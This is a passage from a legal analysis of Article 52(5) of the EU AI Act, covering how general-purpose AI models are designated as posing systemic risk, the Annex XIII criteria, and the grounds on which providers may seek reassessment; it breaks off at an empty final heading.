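# Reassessing a systemic-risk designation under Article 52(5) of the EU AI Act

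## How a model enters the systemic-risk class, and which providers can ask for reassessment

Article 52(5) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lets a company ask the European Commission to reassess its decision to designate one of the company's general-purpose AI models as a model with systemic risk. The company must wait at least six months after the decision before asking, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

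The Commission, the EU's executive body, has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and its AI Office supervises the companies concerned. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and the Commission's power to impose fines under them followed a year later. Unlike the Act, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) (the Guidelines) are not binding. In them, the Commission explains how it reads the Act and will enforce it, and acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company can therefore dispute the Guidelines, but it will have to take its objections first to the Commission, which wrote them.

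### The basic terms

Point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3* entry defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release. The definition includes no numerical threshold, so the Commission's Guidelines give an indicative criterion. To meet it, a model must be trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of training computation) and be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

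The provider is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. This definition, in Article 3(3), is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The provider can be based anywhere. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original.

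Under point 64 of Article 3, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose AI models on record. Systemic risk is a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission accepts in the Guidelines that the standard for high-impact capabilities is relative, not fixed. A model can therefore fall below it without changing, because other models have improved.

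### Article 51 and the compute presumption

Under paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 51* entry, a general-purpose AI model is in the systemic-risk class if it meets either of two conditions. Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities, as shown by appropriate technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks. Under point (b), the Commission decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a).

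Read literally, the words "or an impact" widen the second condition. The European Commission's *Recital 111* entry (recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law) also lists significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so it is debatable how far the Commission could go in designating a very popular model of middling ability.

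Capabilities are difficult to measure, so Article 51(2) adds a compute presumption, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under recital 111, the total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other activities meant to improve the model before deployment. The legislature chose computation because it was one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act entered into force, and it described the figure as an initial threshold that should change over time.

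Article 51(3) says the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts, which are legal acts by which it amends or supplements specified parts of a law, to adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must act if the condition is met, but it has considerable room to judge when a change is necessary. It had not changed the threshold as of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which still has 10^25. The text is weaker evidence that no benchmarks have been added, because an act that only added benchmarks might leave that wording alone. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

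The legislature also left the designation rules unchanged when it amended the Act that summer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, and it does not amend Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for designation. The European Commission's *Article 52* entry accordingly shows no amendment in the consolidated version. The 2026 law does restate Article 97, which governs delegated acts, but it keeps the Commission's powers over the threshold and Annex XIII. Those powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also block an individual delegated act within three months, or six if one of them extends the period.

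### What membership of the class entails

Article 55, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of systemic-risk models duties beyond those that bind every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's summary, they must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

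Open-source developers have more to lose from systemic-risk classification. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 53* entry exempts providers from drawing up technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information on architecture and usage. A similar exemption spares open-source providers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. Neither exemption applies if the model has systemic risk.

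Under the European Commission's *Article 101* entry, providers of general-purpose AI models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. The fixed sum is the maximum for any provider with turnover below EUR 500 million. Providers in the systemic-risk class face the same limits but must meet more obligations. The date those additional obligations begin therefore matters, and it depends on how the provider's model entered the class.

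### Three routes into the class

*Notification.* Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of it becoming known that the model will do so. Because developers allocate computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts and to notify at that stage if the estimate passes the threshold. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The duties begin when the model meets the condition, whether or not the provider contests the classification.

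A provider that wants to contest its model's classification must include its rebuttal with the notification. Article 52(2) allows it to submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider bears the burden of producing the evidence. In the Guidelines, the Commission adds that if a provider challenges the compute presumption, it will examine whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52(2) or (3), and it arguably sets a stricter test than the one the legislature wrote, since an argument may have solid support without making the answer obvious.

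A provider can meet this standard, if at all, mainly by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a model just over that threshold has a stronger case than one trained with ten times as much. In theory, a provider may instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that they create no systemic risk. The Commission does not let providers base this argument on safeguards, which would seem the most natural way to make it. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards count only towards the provider's duty to mitigate them.

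Submitting a rebuttal does not suspend any of the provider's duties. If the Commission intends to reject it, the provider has the right to see a draft decision, respond to it and access the file, and the final decision must give reasons. Rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition. Acceptance releases the provider only from the moment it learns of the decision, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. The release may be temporary, because the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the same model later on the Annex XIII criteria.

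*Designation without notification.* Under the last sentence of Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model that presents systemic risks if it was not notified of the model. According to the European Commission, this designation responds to the provider's breach of its duty to notify, for which the provider may be fined. The provider's duties apply from when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so the provider may already have been infringing Article 55 for months when the Commission makes its decision.

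The preamble is broader. *Recital 113*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers both models that the provider failed to notify and models whose qualification for the class had "not been known". The difference could matter for a model that is about as capable as the best ones but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. In the Commission's view, only its compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify unless a delegated act adds other indicators, so the provider of such a model would have done nothing wrong by not notifying.

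*Designation on the Annex XIII criteria.* Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model after an overall assessment of seven factors, including its training data, autonomy and number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This route is mainly for models that the compute presumption misses. It also has the most lenient timing for providers, because their duties begin only when they learn of the decision.

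### Who may use Article 52(5)

Under Article 52(5), a provider can request reassessment if the Commission has designated its model "pursuant to paragraph 4". Read literally, this covers only designation on the Annex XIII criteria. A provider that notified its model and accepted the classification has no designation to reassess. Neither does a provider whose rebuttal failed, since under Article 52(3) its model "shall be considered" one with systemic risk, and the Act does not call the rejection a designation. A provider that failed to notify does receive a designation, but under paragraph 1 rather than paragraph 4. In paragraph 47 of the Guidelines, the European Commission likewise describes reassessment as available to providers of models designated under Article 52(4).

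The results can look odd. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission designates it under Article 52(4), while a competitor trains a similar model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and notifies the Commission, which rejects its rebuttal. Two years later, both models are far behind the state of the art. The first company can request reassessment and, if it fails, try again after another six months. The second company cannot request reassessment, and it cannot easily submit a second rebuttal either, because a rebuttal has to accompany a notification and the Commission treats later versions that the provider develops from the same main training run as the same model. It could hope for a higher threshold or write to the Commission anyway, but nothing in Article 52 obliges the Commission to consider such a letter.

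Recital 111 gives some support to a broader reading. It refers to a provider whose model "has been designated" as one with systemic risk, without mentioning paragraph 4, and taken alone those words would include a model designated because its provider failed to notify the Commission. The purpose of reassessment also supports the broader reading. If the class is meant to contain models that match the most advanced ones, there is little reason to keep an outdated model in it because of how it entered. The literal reading also has an awkward consequence. Nothing in paragraph 4 excludes a model that its provider should have notified, so the Commission could apparently designate such a model under either paragraph 1 or paragraph 4, and by choosing paragraph 1 it would deprive the provider of the right to request reassessment.

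The literal reading is still stronger. The legislature used the word "designate" in both paragraphs but referred to only one of them in paragraph 5. The sentence in recital 111 directly follows a description of individual decisions on the criteria in the annex, so "designated" most naturally refers to those decisions. A recital can also help interpret an operative provision but cannot override it. The test on reassessment is whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks on the basis of Annex XIII, which implies that the Commission applied Annex XIII the first time. The recital does not help a provider whose rebuttal failed, because its wording also requires a designation. A provider designated because it did not notify the Commission has a better case, particularly if it had no duty to notify, and the Court of Justice might be receptive to it.

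If the literal reading is correct, few providers could request reassessment under Article 52(5). The tens of models that Bertuzzi expected to cross the compute threshold would enter the class by notification, so their providers would not have this right. It would belong mainly to providers of models that the Commission designated despite their being below the threshold, and to the occasional provider whose rebuttal succeeded but whose model the Commission later designated.

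## The criteria for designation and reassessment

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it designates a model under Article 52(4), and the same criteria apply to reassessment. The annex, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, contains one numerical threshold and no definitions. Three criteria concern what went into building the model, two concern what it can do, and two concern how many people and businesses it reaches.

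### Parameters, data and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable values it learns in training. Anyone can count them if the provider publishes the model's weights. Otherwise only the provider knows the number for certain. A high number can overstate a model's ability, because some models use only a small part of their parameters to produce each word. The count can also understate the ability of a small recent model, which may outperform a much larger old one if its provider trained it for longer or on better data.

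The next criterion is the quality or size of the data set, which the annex suggests measuring in tokens, the fragments into which developers break up text for training. Tokens measure only size, and the Act offers no unit for quality. A model trained on a modest set of well-chosen worked solutions may gain far more ability per token than one trained on huge amounts of repetitive web text. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, every provider must publish a summary of its training content. Most must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, but open-source providers outside the systemic-risk class are exempt. The Commission may therefore have to get the details of an open model's training in some other way before it can designate the model.

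Training compute, which also underlies the presumption in Article 51(2), can be measured in FLOP or inferred from a combination of variables such as the estimated cost, time and energy of training. These proxies are useful when a provider has not disclosed its compute, but they all depend on things other than the model. Cost varies with the price of chips and electricity, time with the number of chips, and energy with their efficiency. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a law article on systemic risk in the Act, identifies a weakness in training compute itself. Developers may use less computation to train a model and more when it answers questions, so its abilities can grow while its training compute falls.

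The three criteria also overlap. As the European Commission explains in the Guidelines, training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and so does one with 300 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. High figures for parameters, data and compute together show only that a model's training was large, so a provider could fairly object to a decision that counted them as three separate reasons for designation. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. Article 52(4) is also mainly for models below 10^25 FLOP, so the figures for scale will often weigh against designation, and the Commission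 will have to build its case on the other criteria.

### Modalities and measured capabilities

Modalities are the types of input and output that a model handles, such as text, images or sound. They are easy to observe from outside, but a model that handles more of them is not necessarily more capable. The European Commission considers language the most powerful modality, because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission treats computer code as text. A text-only model may therefore deserve more attention than one that also makes videos.

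Under this criterion the Commission must also consider specific types of input and output, such as biological sequences, and the "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each modality. The Act sets no such thresholds. Separate thresholds for each modality are also hard to reconcile with Article 3(64), which compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models without dividing them by modality. For example, the best image generator on the market might pass a threshold for images yet be far less capable overall than the leading language models.

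Benchmarks and evaluations are the most direct evidence of what a model can do. Under this heading, the annex includes the number of tasks the model can perform without additional training, its adaptability to new tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. The Act does not specify whether "scalability" means that the model improves when given more computing power or that a user can cheaply run thousands of copies of it.

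The provider usually has the best test results, since it can test the model before release and knows how to get the most out of it. Outsiders can test any model they can access. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's capabilities if the questions were in its training data, or understate them if the tester made little effort, and a provider trying to avoid designation has little incentive to make that effort. Once every good model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer separate the leading models from those a year behind, which makes it harder for a provider to prove that its model has fallen behind. Tools further complicate assessment because they often belong to the product built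 around a model, so the same model may look much more autonomous in one product than in another. According to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release.

### Reach and the number of users

Criterion (f) is whether a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market due to its reach. The Commission must presume that it does if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model. The presumption covers only this criterion, so reaching 10,000 business users does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also find a high impact below that number on other evidence. A provider can probably rebut the presumption, though the Act does not explain how.

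The annex counts businesses to which the model "has been made available", whether or not they use it. The presumption therefore probably applies to a model offered on a cloud platform with 50,000 European business customers, even if only 300 of them have tried it. It may not apply to an open model that thousands of companies have downloaded without registering. A sole trader also counts the same as a bank with 60,000 employees.

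The last criterion, the number of registered end-users, has no threshold. The figure of one million that Carey gives is not in the annex. The annex counts only business users in the EU, but it does not limit end-users by location. The number of accounts includes people who signed up and never returned, and leaves out people who use the model without one. The provider may not know how many people use its model through another company's app.

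Another problem is that companies and journalists usually report the number of people using a service, while the criterion applies to a model. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine under a different EU law, which regulates services. The number of ChatGPT users would not show how many people use any one of the models behind it.

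Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, looked for a better measure. Their study is one of six that a pool of outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They examined the Act, set out how wide use could create risk, and compared the advantages and drawbacks of possible measures, but collected no usage data.

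They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing prompts or sending requests from their own software. Reading an article that a model wrote does not count, because otherwise every major model would reach almost every internet user. For apps and websites, they propose counting the registered users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a set period, such as a month, or IP addresses where no registration is required. For programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to a model, they would count the customers who exceed the set number of requests.

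A count of API customers alone could be far too low, since one customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues therefore want every sufficiently large organisation that offers access to a model, including those that merely host someone else's, to report its own user numbers each month. The Commission would then add up the reports for each model. Some people would be counted twice, but they expect the effect to be negligible. They reject public indicators such as downloads and search volume because these do not show how many people use a model, and surveys because people often do not know which model they are using.

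They expect hundreds of organisations to have to report, and suggest that reach should matter only once a model has millions of users. These are educated guesses, and they acknowledge that very little information on usage is public, especially on usage in the EU. They propose starting to collect reports several months before setting the thresholds, but leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand them.

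Their measure would suit reassessment better than the annex's because it would show when a model's use had declined, whereas the number of registered accounts can keep rising after most users have left. But a provider could not calculate their measure alone if other companies also hosted its model.

### What the criteria have to establish

The annex gives no weights or pass mark, and under recital 111 the Commission should make an overall assessment. Carey adds that it is unclear whether the criteria should be read exhaustively or selectively. The words "shall take into account" suggest that the Commission must consider all seven, although a model need not score highly on each. It is less clear whether the Commission may also rely on other facts, such as a model's use in hospitals or power grids.

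The criteria help the Commission decide whether the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those described in point (a) of Article 51(1). The drafting is poor, because point (a) mentions high-impact capabilities but no separate impact. An equivalent impact is presumably one as large as a model with those capabilities would have.

Recital 111 compares a model's capabilities or impact with those "captured by the set threshold", meaning the compute threshold. This could be a much easier test to meet because, as Bertuzzi pointed out, the threshold reflects the technology of 2023. A model that equals a typical 10^25 FLOP model from that year could satisfy the recital while being far behind the current leaders. But the recital cannot replace Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. The Commission might defend the recital's comparison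 by arguing that the compute presumption helps to define point (a), but the presumption is only a means of identifying high-impact capabilities.

### Whether reach alone is enough

Suppose a model has mediocre test scores, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has 40 million users in the EU. The argument for letting the Commission designate it starts from the word "or" in "capabilities or an impact". If only capabilities mattered, "or an impact" would be redundant, and the two criteria on users would be largely redundant too. Recital 111 supports this reading because it refers to reach separately. The European Commission took the same view in its 2025 questions and answers, writing that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "for example through reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is software that helps a model carry out longer tasks).

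Röttger and colleagues argue on policy grounds that a widely used chatbot with a political, racial or cultural bias could gradually shift what millions of people believe, even if it is far from the technological frontier. They think risks from reach are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but are almost certainly materialising already.

Yet Article 3(65) appears to exclude this kind of risk, since it mentions reach only as one way in which a risk from high-impact capabilities can have a significant impact on the market. If a weak model can create the same risk, it is hard to call the risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 itself starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. In the Guidelines, published after the questions and answers, the European Commission accepts a lack of high-impact capabilities as grounds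 for a rebuttal, so it would be awkward for the Commission to reject the same argument in a designation.

The two sides can be partly reconciled if reach can make up for a modest shortfall in capability. A model slightly behind the leaders but used by tens of millions of people could then have an equivalent impact, and the risks would still come from advanced capabilities. This reading gives the words "or an impact" some effect without disregarding the definition, and it is probably the safest basis for a decision. Under this reading, the Commission should not designate the mediocre model with 40 million users for its popularity alone. It would also help a provider whose designated model is still popular but has fallen well behind technically.

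### A standard that moves

The standard for high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects it to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve (Guidelines, paragraph 38). The Commission wrote this about rebuttals, but it was interpreting the definition in Article 3(64), on which the equivalence test also depends. If a designated model scores 80 on a test when the best model scores 82, and the best model a year later scores 95, the provider has a much better case against the designation, although its own model is unchanged. How much better is uncertain, because neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify how many models count as "the most advanced" or how far behind them a model must be to fall below the standard.

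A purely relative standard can also give the wrong answer. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a more capable model appears. The Commission could argue that reassessment concerns whether the model still presents systemic risks, which is slightly different from whether it is still among the best. But the Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, and a provider would rely on that definition. The Commission's questions and answers offer a partial solution by suggesting that membership of the class may also reflect society's adaptation to increasingly advanced models. A provider could then argue that defences have improved since the designation, and the Commission could reply that they have not improved against a particular danger.

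Carey sees this instability as a basic flaw. He argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category and writes that uncertainty into law instead of resolving it. The definition of high-impact capabilities is recursive because it depends on what the best models can do, and the thresholds are backward-looking because they derive from earlier models. Companies can predict the procedure but not the outcome. He also objects that the technical criteria do not identify the harms the law is meant to prevent, which leaves much of that work to the code of practice that AI companies help write.

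Carey does not test his argument against actual designations, but his description of Annex XIII is largely right, since a provider cannot tell from the annex whether its model qualifies. His case against flexibility is weaker. He acknowledges that detailed rules make it harder for regulators to adapt, and he criticises the compute threshold for being rigid as well as unstable. Experts and governments have pressed the Commission to update that threshold, which is the most precise part of the system. A fixed list of capabilities would have become outdated too. The moving standard also gives providers a way out of the class, because a model left unchanged would never drop below a fixed level. Vague standards can become more predictable as an authority publishes decisions applying them, but the Commission does not appear to have published any designation under Article 52(4).

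### The power to amend Annex XIII

The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by amending the annex. Article 52(4), quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, empowers it to do so through delegated acts "by specifying and updating the criteria". For example, it could define a registered business user, set a threshold for end-users or replace registered accounts with monthly users. It is doubtful that it could add an entirely new criterion, because the power covers the criteria already in the annex and, as Carey notes, delegated acts cannot change the essential elements of a law.

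Article 52(4) permits the Commission to change the annex but does not clearly require it to. By contrast, the law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that France wanted the Commission to update the reference criteria and indicators as well as the compute threshold.

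*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document from February 2026 listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the rules it had "de-prioritized". *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) adds that a review of the compute threshold remained a priority, and that it was uncertain whether the lower-priority items could still be adopted that year. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a draft amendment to Annex XIII, so a provider seeking reassessment still has to argue from the original seven criteria.

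## What a reassessment request must show, and when it can be made

Under Article 52(5), a request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Act does not define these words. Paragraph 47 of the European Commission's Guidelines repeats them and adds only that the reasons should explain why the model "no longer presents systemic risks". Most of what follows is therefore inference from the wording, the Commission's views on rebuttals, and how EU courts treat requests to reopen other decisions.

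### The wording

The request must be "reasoned", so the provider has to argue its case as well as supply facts. It should explain how each fact bears on the Annex XIII criteria, which the Commission would use to reassess the model. A list of new benchmark scores with no explanation of their significance is probably not a reasoned request.

"Objective" most likely means that someone other than the provider can check the reason. On this reading, the provider could cite a test result that an outside laboratory can reproduce, but not merely its own belief that the model has become harmless. Others can also check the cost of complying with the Act, but that cost is irrelevant because none of the criteria concerns it.

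The word "detailed" replaced "concrete" late in the drafting. The draft that member states' representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024, reproduced in *Procedure* (2024), required "objective, concrete and new reasons". So did the version in Algolia's *Article 52b*, which is probably older because it still has a placeholder for the annex number. Parliament and the Council had reached political agreement in December 2023, so the new word was probably a linguistic correction and not a change of policy. The two words still differ in meaning, since "The model lost its image input in March" is concrete but hardly detailed. A detailed reason would include the exact date, the versions affected, and test results from before and after the change.

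The last two requirements, "new" and "arisen since the designation decision", overlap, but they can give different results when a provider makes a second request. Suppose the Commission has already reassessed a model and kept the designation. A reason from the first request has still arisen since the designation decision, because Article 52(5) does not reset that date, but it is no longer new to the Commission. The better reading is that a second request needs more than the old reason, although the provider could presumably use that reason to show a trend, such as a gap behind the leading model that has grown from 8 points to 20.

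### Errors and newly discovered facts

An error in the original decision is not a new reason. If the Commission counted 14,000 business users when there were only 9,000, the mistake already existed on the day of designation. The provider's remedy is to challenge the decision in court, and the deadline for doing so expires well before the provider can first request reassessment. But because reassessment concerns whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks, a provider that has some other, new reason can also include the correct current figure in its request, and the Commission would have little justification for using the old one.

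It is less clear whether a provider can rely on new evidence about facts that already existed at designation. Suppose researchers discover a year after designation that the model had memorised the answers to a benchmark on which the Commission relied, and so was never as capable as it seemed. On a strict reading, the request fails, because "still" in the Act and "no longer" in the Guidelines both imply that something about the model or its surroundings has changed. On a broader reading, it may succeed, because Article 52(5) requires new reasons, not new facts, and nobody could have given this reason before the discovery.

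The EU courts' general rule on reopening final decisions gives the broader reading some support. In *Inpesca v Commission* (2001), a company had asked the Commission in 1998 to reconsider its seven-year-old refusal to subsidise a fishing vessel. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that a fact is new if neither the applicant nor the administration knew or could have known of it at the time of the earlier decision. A fact that emerges after the decision qualifies all the more clearly. The fact must also be substantial, meaning it could substantially alter the applicant's situation. The General Court still applies this rule. In *DR v European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority* (2025), a staff dispute, it found the action inadmissible because there was no substantial new fact.

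The analogy is imperfect because "arisen since the designation decision" resembles the court's description of facts that emerge later. The legislature may have chosen those words to exclude older facts that nobody knew about. A provider could try to avoid this problem by invoking the general rule alongside Article 52(5), since the court in *Inpesca* treated the general rule as separate from a special reconsideration procedure in the fisheries legislation. But that procedure had a different purpose, carrying unfunded applications over to the next year's budget. Article 52(5) deals with the same subject as the general rule, so the Commission could argue that the legislature had replaced the rule with a stricter one.

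Even the broader reading would help few providers, because it excludes facts they could have known. A provider could have searched its own training data for benchmark questions before the designation. It would have a better case if the flaw was found with a testing method that did not exist at the time. Excluding such facts also stops a provider from withholding a poor test result during the designation procedure and producing it six months later.

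### Grounds that could succeed

*Other models have overtaken the designated model.* This is usually the best ground, since the standard for high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models. Article 52(5) does not require the reason to concern the provider's own model, so a competitor's release can count. When the European Commission considers a rebuttal, it asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification (Guidelines, paragraph 39). For a reassessment, the comparison would naturally be made at the time of reassessment.

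The provider should run the same tests on its own model and on the current leading models, with the same tools and number of attempts, because otherwise a gap in scores might come from differences in testing. It should include the benchmarks that the Commission used in its decision, even if newer ones would support its case better. If its model is far behind in most subjects but still close to the best in biology, the provider's case would be weaker than the model's average score suggests.

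*Users have left.* A fall in users bears on two of the criteria. On a literal reading, however, a model that "has been made available" to 10,000 business users has passed that threshold permanently. The provider can answer that "still" in Article 52(5) requires current figures. On that reading, it could bring the number below 10,000 by withdrawing the model from a cloud platform, although this would remove only the presumption of a high impact. Deleting dormant accounts would also reduce the official count, but not the number of people who use the model, so the Commission would have good reason to ask for figures on active use.

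Röttger and colleagues believe that a systemic-risk status based on reach would need regular reassessment, for example every month, as models become more or less widely used. Under Article 52(5), a provider whose users leave in the second month after designation must wait until six months after designation to request reassessment.

*The provider has removed tools or modalities.* For example, the provider might stop the model from running code or accepting biological sequences. Such a change is easy to date and check, and it bears directly on the criteria. However, it may affect only the product around the model, not the model itself. If the provider's website rejects biological sequences but the model can still process them for customers who connect their own software, little has changed. Retraining the model so that it can no longer process them would be much better evidence.

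*Better evaluations show weaker capabilities.* If the request uses a new test to prove that the original assessment was wrong, it faces the objection that it relies on old facts. The provider can often avoid this objection by using the same test to show how the model compares with its competitors today. For example, a benchmark whose answers the model has not memorised might put it 15 points behind the current leader, which is a present fact regardless of what the Commission believed at designation.

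*The Commission has amended Annex XIII.* The Commission would presumably apply the criteria in force at the time of reassessment. If it replaced the threshold of 10,000 registered business users with one of 50,000 active business users, a provider with 14,000 would have an objective and new reason. In *Inpesca*, the Court of First Instance held that a mere proposal for a regulation could not alter the company's situation, so a request based on a draft amendment would probably be too early. The court also held that a judgment can never by itself be a new fact. A ruling in another provider's case that interpreted Annex XIII narrowly might therefore not justify a request, although the Commission would have to follow that interpretation in any reassessment it carried out.

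### Size, training compute and later versions

A model's parameter count and training compute rarely help a reassessment request, because they describe how the provider built the model and do not fall as it ages. A provider may be right that a figure that was impressive at designation is now ordinary, but this is the same as saying that other models have overtaken its model.

Releasing a smaller version does not free the provider from the designation either, because the European Commission treats versions from the same large pre-training run as one model (Guidelines, paragraph 23). This includes versions made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. If a provider compressed a designated model from 90 billion parameters to 12 billion, the Commission would still consider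 it the designated model. The provider might dispute this if the smaller model had its own large pre-training run and learned from the original only afterwards.

The provider has a better argument for reassessment if it withdraws the original model and leaves only the small version on the market. A model can change during its lifetime, and the version still available to customers would be less capable than the one the Commission designated. The argument fails if the original remains available elsewhere.

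The Commission's broad definition of a model also makes reassessment harder for providers that keep improving their models. Regular updates may retain customers, but they keep the model close to its competitors, and further training adds to its total compute. A model designated at 7 × 10^24 FLOP would pass the compute threshold if its provider used another 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train it further. The provider would then have to notify the Commission, and a successful reassessment of the original designation would not by itself remove the model from the systemic-risk class. A successor with a new pre-training run is a separate model, so the old designation should not extend to it.

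### Openly released weights

A provider that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies. It can remove the official download and close its own service, but other companies can keep hosting the model and anyone can attach new tools to it. The provider also cannot count users directly. Public figures such as downloads, a measure Röttger and colleagues reject, do not show when use has fallen below a threshold.

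The provider could instead report the number of users of its own service and ask the largest hosts for monthly figures on active users in the EU. They have these figures or can easily obtain them, but Article 52(5) does not oblige the hosts to share them. If several major hosts have dropped the model, dated announcements would be supporting evidence. The provider should also state what it cannot measure, such as use on companies' private servers, because an unexplained gap would make its figures less credible.

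When a model's weights are open, any laboratory can download them and repeat the provider's capability tests without the provider's cooperation, which makes the results about as objective as they can be. The provider would therefore usually do better to show that the model has fallen behind technically than that people have stopped using it.

### Safety measures

A provider may not be able to show that its model no longer presents systemic risks by pointing to better safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. The European Commission rejects this argument when providers use it in rebuttals (paragraph 40 of the Guidelines), but its paragraph on reassessment does not discuss safeguards, so extending the exclusion to reassessment is an inference.

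There are good reasons to disregard safeguards at reassessment too. The Commission's explanation at the notification stage, that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, applies equally after designation. Annex XIII does not mention safeguards. Accepting them as grounds for ending a designation would also be circular, because Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to mitigate those risks. If safeguards could end a designation, the provider would no longer have to maintain them under that article.

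However, the Commission put the exclusion in the part on rebuttals and did not repeat it seven paragraphs later. A provider often has to submit a rebuttal before training has finished, when its safeguards are untested. By the time of reassessment, it may have months of records showing how they performed. The question under the Act is also whether the model still presents systemic risks, and a safeguard that reliably prevents serious harm seems relevant to that question in the ordinary sense of the words.

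The Commission would probably apply paragraph 40 to reassessment, and the circularity argument is strong enough that a court might agree. But some safety measures change what the model can do. If a provider removes knowledge of dangerous viruses from the model itself, and testers cannot restore it through further training, the model has lost a capability. The provider should present this as a change under the capability criterion and have the model tested with its filters off, because poor results that depend on the filters would show only that the filters work.

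### The two six-month periods

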